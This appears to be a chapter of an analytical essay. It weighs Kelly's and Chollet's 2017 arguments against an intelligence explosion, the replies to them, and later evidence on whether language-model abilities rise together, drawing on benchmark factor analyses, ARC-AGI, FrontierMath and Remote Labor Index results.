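By 2017 the objections to an intelligence explosion were scattered across book reviews, talks, blog posts and short answers on Edge. Two essays from that year combined them into general arguments and became the most cited versions. Kevin Kelly, the technology writer who had replied to Lanier, wrote one in April. François Chollet wrote the other in November, five years after the blog post in which he simulated a field running out of good discoveries. By then he worked at Google and had created Keras, a popular library for building neural networks. Other sceptics were still using the essays years later. Mind Matters (2018) presented Chollet's argument, and Mind Matters (2020) opened an article with one of Kelly's examples, the memory of squirrels.

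### Kelly's five counter-claims

The online magazine Backchannel published Kelly's essay on 25 April 2017 as *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017). On his blog, The Technium, it is called *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. Nine experts on a conference panel had recently agreed that superhuman AI was inevitable and not far away. Kelly thought this expectation rested on five assumptions that had no evidence, and he countered each with a claim he called a "heresy".

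| Assumption | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
| AI will become a general-purpose intelligence like our own | People do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the emulation of human thought in other materials |
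| Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly pointed out that nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus in order of intelligence. He wrote that squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. He compared the single line of intelligence in Bostrom's book to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with people at the top. That picture is wrong because the bacteria alive today have been evolving for as long as we have.

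This is decent evidence that intelligence has many dimensions. But Kelly concluded from this that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, which doesn't follow. If a person scores 50 in planning, 60 in arithmetic and 40 in memory, and a machine scores 50, 60 and 90, the machine has a higher total whatever positive weights one gives the three abilities. Even without a total, a system that is at least as good at everything and better at something is clearly ahead.

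So having many dimensions makes some comparisons impossible, but not all. Kelly may well be right about most pairs of minds. If two minds have ten unrelated abilities and neither has any general advantage, the chance that one mind leads in all ten is 1 in 512. Even a machine with a 99% chance of leading in each of 100 unrelated abilities would lead in all of them only about 37% of the time. This is one reason it matters that Bostrom's definition requires superiority in "virtually all" domains rather than every one.

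*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, answered Kelly with an example from baseball. A center fielder has to run, throw, hit accurately and hit with power. By the author's own account, every center fielder in the major leagues is far better than the author at all four. A reader objected in the comments that we know which skills make up center fielding but not which ones make up intelligence. That would make it hard to say that a machine had overtaken people in everything, but we can still compare a machine and a person at a particular kind of work, such as AI research.

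Kelly relied on comparisons like this himself. He predicted that no single AI would do everything we do better than we do, just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. This prediction can be true or false only if "better at everything we do" means something. Nine years earlier, he had written that nothing seemed to prevent people from building a machine as smart as themselves, and probably a smarter one. If we set aside the claim that such comparisons are meaningless, we are left with the factual question of how much of what people do a single system can do at least as well.

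### Trade-offs in brains and in machines

Kelly expected a negative answer because he thought engineers can't optimise everything at once. A mind built like a Swiss army knife would do many things fairly well but nothing very well. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel took this further in a July 2017 post, which he later republished in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He asked readers to imagine an organism that is fitter than every other species in that species' own environment. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria in deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. One can define such a creature, but nobody could build it, and Hoel thought the same was true of a superintelligence. He also cited an experiment in which researchers tried simple AI programs on a range of computer games and found that none did well on every game.

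The blogger Kaura replied to both men in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura accepted that every mind faces trade-offs but argued that many of ours come from biology. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Cortical neurons are already close to the size at which they would start to fire at random. Brains have to run on the little energy a body can spare, and evolution shaped them largely for getting along with other people rather than for doing science. A machine would escape most of these limits. It might also be able to switch off one way of thinking when it interferes with another, which people mostly can't do.

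Kaura's argument convincingly removes one reason for placing the limit near the human level, but as Kaura admits, nobody knows where the trade-offs for machines lie. Hoel's organism is also a poor model of what Bostrom had in mind, because it has to beat every specialist on Earth, while a superintelligence has to beat only humans. People are themselves a partial counterexample. They couldn't survive in a deep-sea vent, and tardigrades can survive things that would kill people, but Kaura noted that people can clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they want to.

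Hoel has since added a note to his post saying that he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible, but expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He also acknowledges that single AI systems now do very well at several tasks without switching between separate modules, which is a large concession because the games experiment had been part of his evidence. Researchers can test this dispute too. If Kelly and Hoel were right, making a system better at some tasks should regularly make it worse at others.

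### Silicon, limits and exponential growth

Kelly's third argument was that people who expect human-like minds in silicon rely on the Church–Turing thesis, which assumes unlimited time and memory. He argued that when a mind has to run in real time, its material affects how it thinks. He thought that only something like living brain tissue could think very much as people do, and that the more closely engineers copied that tissue, the more sensible it would be to make a human instead.

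He may be right about this. If so, emulating a human brain on a computer, one of Bostrom's routes to superintelligence, is less likely to work. The other routes remain open, since a superintelligence doesn't have to think like us. Kelly's own comparison with flight illustrates this. Engineers took inspiration from flapping wings but ended up with propellers and fixed wings, which he called "alien flying", and their aircraft are much faster than birds.

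He also argued that nothing physical is infinite, so intelligence is probably finite as well, and he asked what evidence there was that humans are not the limit. Speed is finite too, but light is about 25 million times as fast as the best human sprinter, and a reader of Hoel's post observed that people have had no trouble building machines faster than any human. Kelly had no more evidence for a limit close to us than his opponents had for one far away. His book *The Inevitable*, which he quoted, contained a counterexample. Its list of possible minds superior to ours in some way includes Good's machine, a mind that can create a greater mind that can create a greater one still. Kelly listed it separately from a mind that can make only one greater mind and a mind that can change its own code.

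Kelly also repeated his 2014 complaint that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially. This time he had asked Ray Kurzweil for evidence about the outputs. Kurzweil answered that AI improves by levels, and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so levels arrive at a steady pace. Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an explosion. His reading is right if every level adds the same amount of ability, but Kurzweil never said how much each level adds.

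The experts Kelly consulted agreed that there was no metric for intelligence. There is now at least a candidate, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 458*. It combines scores from more than 40 benchmarks into one number for each model, and that number has risen steadily from model to model. This doesn't settle whether AI is improving exponentially, because the index doesn't define how many points make a system twice as capable.

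### Thinkism

The last counter-claim is the oldest and dates from Kelly's 2008 Technium post *Thinkism*, his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagined people recognising a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said "not much" would happen the next day. He contrasted this with a scenario in which the AI solves protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories and has the parts for a nanotechnology factory two days later.

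Kelly objected that knowledge comes from experiments, and experiments take time. No one can speed up the metabolism of a cell. Physicists a thousand times as smart as today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. In the 2017 essay he added that simulations don't avoid this delay. A simulation is faster than the real thing only if it leaves something out, he argued, and scientists have to check against reality whether the omission matters.

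This is the strongest part of his case. Suppose a project takes ten years, six spent thinking and four spent waiting for cells to grow. A mind that thinks a million times as fast would still need slightly more than four years, so it would finish the project only about two and a half times as fast.

A reply called *Think Twice* (2013) questioned whether the four years are fixed. Researchers can run experiments faster, more efficiently or in parallel, or choose better ones. If sixteen drug tests take three months each, one laboratory needs four years to run them one after another, while sixteen laboratories need three months. That works only if no test's design depends on another's result, but a better scientist might also need fewer tests. *Think Twice* notes that ancient civilisations had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, yet nobody is known to have flown one before 1783.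 They lacked the thinking, but the example doesn't show whether the same is true of ageing or cancer, where Kelly thought the data were missing.

AlphaFold partly supports both sides. It can predict in minutes a protein shape that might once have taken a laboratory months or years to determine, so a good enough program can replace many slow experiments. But it learned to do this from more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had determined through such experiments.

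Kelly also applied the charge of thinkism to self-improvement. He argued that a machine could not invent a smarter one by thinking hard, because that also takes data, experiments, and trial and error. He was right about what it takes, but AI experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for biological processes. They do have to wait for processors, and how long depends on how many a company has and how cleverly it uses them. There is therefore an answer to how much AI research would speed up if the thinking became almost instant, but nobody had it in 2017.

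Kelly ended more cautiously than his title suggests. He allowed that he could be wrong and put the chance of some kind of AI singularity at "greater than zero". He also agreed with OpenAI that people should engineer friendly AIs. He compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which deserves some attention but shouldn't govern city planning. The comparison is reasonable if the probabilities are similar, but astronomers can count asteroids, and Kelly had nothing similar on which to base his estimate. In October 2026, according to a feed of posts from The Technium (2026), he still considered "one huge AI in the sky" a less likely future than one full of AI that people hardly notice.

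### Chollet on brains and their situations

Chollet called his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", and later softened "impossibility" to "implausibility". He complained on Twitter that he had received only insults and "braindead arguments" in response. Eliezer Yudkowsky then answered at length in December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), quoting the essay passage by passage and disputing nearly all of it. He stressed that he was judging Chollet's arguments and not trying to prove that an explosion would happen.

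Chollet began with the idea that intelligence is situational. He thought a mind works only together with a body, an environment and an upbringing, so it was a mistake to treat intelligence as a property of a brain in a jar. He appealed to the no free lunch theorem, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "profoundly annoyed" by this because he found the theorem irrelevant. Chollet also suggested that a human brain in the body of an octopus would probably not survive more than a few days, since it comes with built-in expectations about hands and eyes. His other example was children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, and never acquire human language or behaviour.

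These examples conflict. As a reader pointed out in a LessWrong discussion, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, the octopus is supposed to show that much is built into a brain, while the feral child is supposed to show that little is.

Yudkowsky replied that people learn to drive cars and fly planes, which their ancestors never did, and he expected that they could also learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console. On feral children, he argued that evolution tends to rely on whatever the environment always provides. The part of the brain that handles vision needs light in childhood to develop, but that doesn't mean the light contains the design. He agreed that any mind needs some experience before it can handle a new situation, but Chollet's argument required the stronger claim that it always needs a lot.

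Yudkowsky's main evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without the upbringing that Chollet considered essential. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and every master learns from books and other players. AlphaGo, the earlier program that beat the best human players, started from a large collection of human games. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from only the rules, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human.

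Learning Go this way differs sharply from learning to do science, although Yudkowsky did not think so. Go has exact rules, so a computer can play millions of practice games and determine for certain who won each. Nobody has a simulator like that for medicine or diplomacy. AI research falls in between, because a program can often measure automatically whether a new training method works better, but each measurement may take a lot of computing. So the case proves that Chollet's principle has exceptions but leaves open whether AI design is one of them.

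The word "general" drew more argument than it deserved. Chollet said that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. Yudkowsky replied that humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon. Both statements are true, and no experiment could decide between them. In a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet himself said that every intelligent system has some degree of generality.

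### Is the brain the bottleneck?

Chollet then argued that circumstances hold people back more than their brains do. If brains were decisive, he reasoned, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they generally don't. In the podcast interview he said that Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that many people today are probably just as gifted but haven't had that opportunity.

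Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, had expected to dislike the essay but agreed with this part. He wrote that a few individuals have changed the course of history, but usually not through intelligence alone. He gave the example of William James Sidis, a famous prodigy whose life turned out rather sadly.

The blogger Flo Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, drew the opposite lesson from Einstein. Many physicists in 1905 had professorships, libraries and colleagues, but Einstein, a clerk with none of these, discovered special relativity. Since many people had opportunities as good as his or better, Crivello thought Einstein's brain was what was rare.

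Neither reading of Einstein is much evidence about machines, because people differ so little from one another in ability. If researchers' abilities vary by only 10%, while luck and opportunity can multiply their achievements by ten, ability will seem hardly to matter. But someone with ten times the usual ability would gain as much from it as others gain from the best luck. Yudkowsky made this argument using chimpanzees. Nothing the smartest chimpanzee accomplishes would lead anyone to predict a Moon landing, so the best example of a familiar kind of brain doesn't show what a very different brain could do.

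Yudkowsky was most surprised by Chollet's statement that brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". He imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times as fast but have to use ordinary computers, and guessed that progress might become 50 times as fast. If researchers otherwise worked exactly as before, thinking would have to take up about 98% of their time now to allow a gain that large. If it took up half, progress would only double. Yudkowsky expected them to adapt by choosing smaller experiments, so his guess doesn't require quite such a high share. Neither man had measurements to support his claim. This was the most useful disagreement in the exchange, because they expected very different things to happen once AI took over part of the work.

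### Civilisation as the designer

Chollet thought most human intelligence lies outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. He argued that none of the billions of people who have lived has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own, and that only civilisation could do so, over a long time. He then asked whether the resulting AIs could design something greater than themselves, and answered, "No, no more than any of us can."

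A participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that the same reasoning from past failure would rule out ever solving any unsolved problem, since everyone who has tried so far has failed. That criticism of the inference is fair, but Chollet's observation that big inventions take many people still holds.

The better reply is that an AI can be more than a single brain. Crivello pointed out that once people have built one capable AI, they can run a million copies of it, which they can't do with a gifted human. The copies could use the same books and computers as everyone else. Yudkowsky added that human groups combine their abilities badly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online, guided by four strong players. One game is weak evidence, and chess may suit a lone expert better than research does. Still, if a million copies can divide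 up the work of AI research, no single copy needs to be able to do it alone.

Chollet did expect civilisation to use AIs to build better AIs. He denied only that this would change the pace of a process already under way. In the later paper *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, like Chollet, reject the idea of a single giant mind and of intelligence as one quantity. Unlike him, they describe what is happening as an intelligence explosion, a social one in which people are deeply involved.

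### Science as a self-improving system

Chollet's last argument was that there is no need to speculate about recursive self-improvement, because examples are everywhere. Better robots build better robots, and richer investors have more to invest. Science is the closest example, because it produces computers and instruments that help scientists do more of it. But he held, as he had in 2012, that scientific output has grown only linearly while the resources put into it have grown exponentially. In his view, something else always becomes a bottleneck. As a field grows, for instance, newcomers have more to learn, researchers spend more time keeping up with one another, and the cheap experiments are already done.

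Chollet went too far when he wrote that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant factor. Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has grown roughly this way for a long time by getting around one bottleneck after another. The wealth of an investor who earns 5% a year also grows this way, at least for a while, and Chollet had used investing as an example himself. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science and blamed bureaucracy. Barak disagreed, because he thought science was accelerating as its results kept producing better tools. He expected that to continue without anyone simulating a population of geniuses.

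They may have been measuring different things. Suppose scientists make one major discovery every ten years and each raises economic output by 20%. After a century there have been ten discoveries, and output is about 6.2 times as high. Progress is then linear if measured by discoveries and exponential if measured by output. Chollet relied on a study in which experts rated the significance of past discoveries, and such ratings can stay flat while the number of things people can do with the discoveries multiplies.

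Chollet also weakened his own argument in the podcast interview by saying that the resources going into science adjust to keep progress linear, because that is what the scientific community expects. If so, the straight line partly reflects how much people chose to invest, and we can't use it to predict what would happen if the amount of research suddenly rose a hundredfold. He said he was only questioning a dominant story, not offering anything like a mathematical proof.

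What he needed, and what Yudkowsky needed just as much, was a measurement of how much further each doubling of research effort takes AI.

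## Do machine abilities rise together? Evidence since 2018

In 2015, the critics who held that intelligence is not one quantity could not have tested whether machines' abilities rise together, because almost every AI system did a single job. A chess program, for example, could not attempt a translation test at all.

Language models removed this obstacle. A program trained to predict the next word of web text can attempt an algebra problem, a history exam or a piece of code. Hundreds of these programs now exist, and researchers can give them all the same tests and look for a general factor, as psychologists have done with people since Spearman. If Tooby was right that cleverness at one thing brings stupidity at others, models that score high on one test should tend to score low on another. A model that leads on one test should usually lead on the rest if "more intelligent" means roughly what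 Good took it to mean.

### How the analysis works

Here are invented scores for three models on three tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 60 |

Mathematics and coding scores rise together, so their correlation is 1. But A scores higher than B in history, so history's correlation with each of the other tests is only 0.5.

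Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, is a way to summarise such a table. The researcher first rescales the tests to have the same average and the same spread, so that each contributes one unit of variance, for a total of three. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, on condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.63 for mathematics, 0.63 for coding and 0.46 for history. The weighted sum has a variance of 2.37, or 79% of the total.

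On this general component, A scores −1.5, B −0.6 and C 2.1. One number per model captures most of the table, but it ranks B above A and doesn't show that A is better at history.

A general factor must account for a large share of the variance, and its weights must all have the same sign. If models that were good at mathematics were always bad at history, a single component would account for all the variance in those two tests, but its weights would have opposite signs, so it would not show a general ability.

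The percentage also depends on the number of tests. If every pair among $k$ tests has the same positive correlation $r$, the largest component accounts for

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

of the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 67% for three tests, 55% for ten and 51% for forty. So a study with five tests can report a much higher figure than a study with forty, even if abilities are equally related in both.

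### One factor or three

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, which they believed was the first study of its kind. They concluded that the models' abilities are "not monolithic". Three factors fitted the scores best: comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, or predicting the next piece of text (31%), and reasoning (17%). The fit was rather poor, as expected with 29 models, but a second method better suited to small samples gave much the same three groups.

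Later studies mostly found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started from a public list of 3,862 models, removed near-duplicates and kept 591. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in people.

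That comparison is slightly biased towards higher correlations for machines. Models don't get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions, and longer tests contain less noise, which raises the correlations between them. Nine of the 12 tests also came from a single collection of exam questions called MMLU, and all 12 consisted of text. The three tests of specialised knowledge had correlations of 0.98 or more with one another, so they measured nearly the same thing. Even so, the six shortest tests had an average correlation of 0.63.

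*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared 77 models from 21 families on eight tests. One component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and three explained about 97%. The two smaller components emphasised reasoning and programming. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for eight tests of Danish, with one component explaining 75%.

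The research group Epoch AI has worked with the most varied tests. Its capabilities index uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and tests on a single scale, so that a model's expected score depends on how far its ability exceeds the test's difficulty. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. If models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one, A and C can be compared through B. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the index predicts scores on its 39 tests very well, which it would not do if models' strengths on different tests were largely unrelated. In a separate component analysis of the same data, one component explained about half the variance, and the weights shown for it were all positive.

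*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) followed a smaller group of models over time.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% for three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
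| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | drawn from 39 | about 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% after a correction for release date |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |

The three-factor result is less of an exception than it looks. The three factors were positively correlated, at 0.22 to 0.51, so there could still be a weaker general factor above them. One of them also came mostly from tests of raw text prediction, which the other studies did not include. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to the data, arguing that factor analysis needs a set of tests covering most of the relevant abilities, and that psychologists spent decades putting one together for people.

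This evidence counts against Kelly's claim that "smarter than" has no meaning, at least when comparing language models with each other. Poggio's "rather independent problems" don't look very independent either. But both men were making claims about minds in general, and these models are alike in many ways.

### Why the scores rise together

A shared factor in test scores need not come from a shared mechanism. Suppose coding and medicine require separate training data, and each point on a test of either costs a company $1 million. Three companies have budgets of $40 million, $80 million and $160 million, and each splits its budget evenly between the two. Their models score 20, 40 and 80 on both tests. The scores correlate perfectly and one component explains all the variation, although nothing a model learns about coding helps it with medicine.

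Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation. Under the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model at everything. The two explanations predict roughly the same scores.

The difference matters for the intelligence explosion. If the deep explanation is right, a machine that improved its successor's ability at AI research would probably also make the successor better at medicine and persuasion. If the contingent one is right, somebody would have to pay to improve each of those other abilities separately.

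There is good evidence that money and computing power explain much of the general factor. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models built in the same way, the factor rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the computation used in training, so each tenfold increase in computation raises it by about the same amount. They could also use it to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent from the scores of much weaker models on simple tests. But being able to make such predictions doesn't show whether one ability is growing or many are growing side by side.

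Shared training data is another likely cause. Most models are trained on overlapping collections of web text, so training on more of it may improve a model's scores in both history and algebra. Companies also work to raise their models' scores on all the tests they know their customers look at.

Differences in release date explain part of the correlation between tests. A model from 2025 beats a model from 2019 at nearly everything, so scores on different tests rise together, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary across children of different ages. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between tests, but warns that tests with results from many different years will show higher correlations for this reason alone. To correct for this, Krakauer estimated how a typical model's scores rose with release date and analysed only the differences from that trend. The general component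 fell from 90% to 77% and all the correlations stayed positive, so release dates inflate the general factor but do not fully account for it.

Krakauer also thinks the factor has been shrinking. On four tests, the general component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared. The first figure is based on eight models and the second on four, and Krakauer calls the later result descriptive. Ceiling effects may also have lowered the second figure. Once the best models all score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate across tests.

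A test of something unusual that no developer had prepared for would separate the two explanations. If models' scores on it followed the general component, that would favour the deep explanation. Epoch AI proposes such a test but points out that outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't easily tell what counts as unusual.

### What is left of Tooby's trade-off

Krakauer concluded from the same data that models gain one ability partly at the expense of another. After he removed the general component from the five tests, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24.

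Most of that average results from how the leftovers are calculated. If you subtract a student's average from each of their five exam marks, the leftovers must add up to zero, so if one is positive, others must be negative, even if studying one subject doesn't harm performance in another. For five tests with equal weights and equal variation, the average correlation between leftovers must be −1/4. Krakauer's weights were nearly equal, and his average was almost exactly this. The pattern within the leftovers is more informative. Competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic grouped with coding. But with the time trend removed and the general component left in, even the least related pair, school arithmetic and graduate-level science, had a correlation of 0.47.

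As with people, positive correlations don't rule out trade-offs inside a single model. To look for those, researchers have to change a model and see what gets worse. Burnell and colleagues come closer to this. Many of their models had undergone instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to carry out requests instead of just continuing a text. Tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), which looks like Tooby's law.

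The individual scores show a different pattern. The table compares four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 with their tuned versions, called InstructGPT. A score of zero is the average of all 29 models.

| Parameters (billions) | Language modelling, GPT-3 | Language modelling, InstructGPT | Reasoning, GPT-3 | Reasoning, InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | −0.51 | −4.00 | −0.57 | −0.54 |
| 6.7 | −0.14 | −1.65 | −0.57 | −0.58 |
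| 13 | 0.10 | −0.99 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| 175 | 0.13 | 0.45 | −0.02 | 3.11 |

The three smaller tuned models are much worse at language modelling than their untuned counterparts and hardly any better at reasoning, whereas the largest is far better at reasoning and no worse at language modelling. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the smallest models may have lacked the capacity to absorb the extra training without losing some of what they had already learned. The models in each pair may differ in more than their tuning, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. Still, the results are what one would expect if trade-offs come from limited capacity and ease as capacity grows.

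Epoch AI found another candidate in the second component of its data, which was smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". It considered this slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had focused on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

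If this had been Tooby's kind of trade-off, more skill as an agent should have kept Claude weak at mathematics. About a year later, an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The earlier weakness seems to have reflected what the company was working on at the time. Tooby's claim still holds when a model has too little capacity or its developers have too little money, but not in general.

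### Models line up, but people don't fit the line

All these studies compare machines with machines. That leaves out the comparison Bostrom cared about, as another invented table shows.

| | Mathematics | Unfamiliar puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 5 |
| Model B | 70 | 10 |
| Model C | 95 | 20 |
| Person | 30 | 90 |

The correlation between the two tests is 0.97 among the three models, so in a factor analysis one ability would explain nearly all the variation in their scores. But the person's scores fall well off the line through the models' scores. Model C beats the other models on both tests and is still far behind the person at puzzles. Abilities can therefore rise together while the profile remains very uneven, and we can't infer from a strong general factor when machines will pass people at everything.

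François Chollet designed tests to find this kind of gap. In 2019, two years after his essay on the intelligence explosion, he argued that a high score on an ordinary test shows skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, instead tests how well a system copes with something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. For instance, a blue shape in the first grid of a pair might appear in the second grid moved sideways until it touches a red one. The solver must work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid.

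For years language models did badly at this. In a talk in August 2024, Chollet argued that they could not scale up to general intelligence and that their apparent progress came largely from people patching one weakness after another. He favoured combining deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits the examples. A few months later, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76% on the original puzzles, or 87% with more computing power, up from 32% for its predecessor, o1. Chollet acknowledged a significant breakthrough. He had changed his mind about what such systems can do, though this doesn't by itself withdraw his claim that bottlenecks keep progress linear.

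A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, reopened the gap, with o3 scoring about 4% in early tests, but scores again rose quickly. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24.03%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% in 2026 and that the best, Yi-Chia Chen's, reached 91.25%. These scores come from systems entered in this contest, so they don't show that a general-purpose model has the same ability. Faisal credits the year's progress partly to symbolic reasoning, which is close to the approach Chollet had recommended.

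By then Chollet's foundation had moved on to ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the earlier versions measured passive reasoning, while this one requires an agent to adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments. These environments are small games without stated rules or goals, so the agent has to work out both by experiment.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in the mathematics of networks, but it at first scored low on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to the way the test ran the model. The model's score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. It also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model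 on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

A person who had to play a game while forgetting earlier thoughts would also look stupid. So some gaps between a model's abilities are partly due to its equipment. These gaps are still real, because a user gets the model together with its equipment, but they may close very quickly. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for a newer model that could carry notes forward. Faisal reports 100% in December for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with a special setup.

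### The Riemann hypothesis and freelance work

The widest gap in late 2026 was between mathematics and ordinary paid work. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a fully computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

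The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. In the same comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, although it had solved nearly everything in Tier 4. A system can therefore be better at research mathematics than almost anyone and still fail to match a human professional on most freelance projects.

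Davis and Kelly said that measuring intelligence on a single scale would hide this kind of uneven profile, and the profile is good evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

Still, 41.3% is somewhat better than it sounds, because a second, equally good freelancer would not win or draw every comparison and so would not score 100% either. The best agent scored only 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025, so the score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. Over the same period, models went from failing most of Tier 4 to exhausting it, so both abilities rose, though they are at very different levels.

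Part of the difference may come from how easily a computer can check the work. A program can verify proofs and reward a model for correct ones millions of times, but nobody has an equally reliable program for deciding whether a client will like an animation. If so, progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how soon machines will master work that only people can judge.

The popularity of certain tests can also skew the evidence. Popular test collections contain many similar tasks, which makes abilities look more closely related than they are. Epoch AI suspects there is also an opposite bias, because tests that the best models fail attract attention. Tests based on puzzle games and freelance projects became well known partly because machines did badly on them.

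### Whether "superintelligence" is a coherent idea

In 2022, before most of these results, Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued about whether "superintelligence" describes anything that could exist. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson relayed a question from the blogger Sarah Constantin, who asked why a machine could not have far more of whatever the general factor of intelligence measures, given that Pinker accepts the factor as real and useful in people.

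Pinker replied that the factor describes differences between people and is irrelevant to AI. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems, but nobody learns how engines work from the rating, or how to build a supercar by extrapolating it. He added that if superintelligence meant very high IQ scores, it had existed since the 1970s, because a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person. He also noted that a statistician can always extract a main component from correlated tests.

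He was right about all of this, and his last point also applies to the studies of language models. But besides finding a component, those studies show that it is large, that its weights have the same sign, and that it helps to predict results on other tests. Pinker's car rating would likewise be more informative than he suggests if it predicted how well next year's model would drive.

His main comparison was with Superman. He argued that "superpower" can be defined as flight, X-ray vision, great strength and so on, and that machines have each of these abilities, but that no single physiology provides them all. Aaronson answered with an imaginary nineteenth-century sceptic who hears that one device will play music, keep a calendar, order food and do difficult calculations. The sceptic asks what could be gained by bundling such different abilities together. Although each ability was hard to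 achieve, as the sceptic thought, it did make sense to combine them.

Developments since 2018 fit Aaronson's example better than Pinker's. The same language model can now write code, prove theorems and translate. The lack of a single "physiology" is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss a machine with broad abilities, though this doesn't make a machine that excels at everything inevitable.

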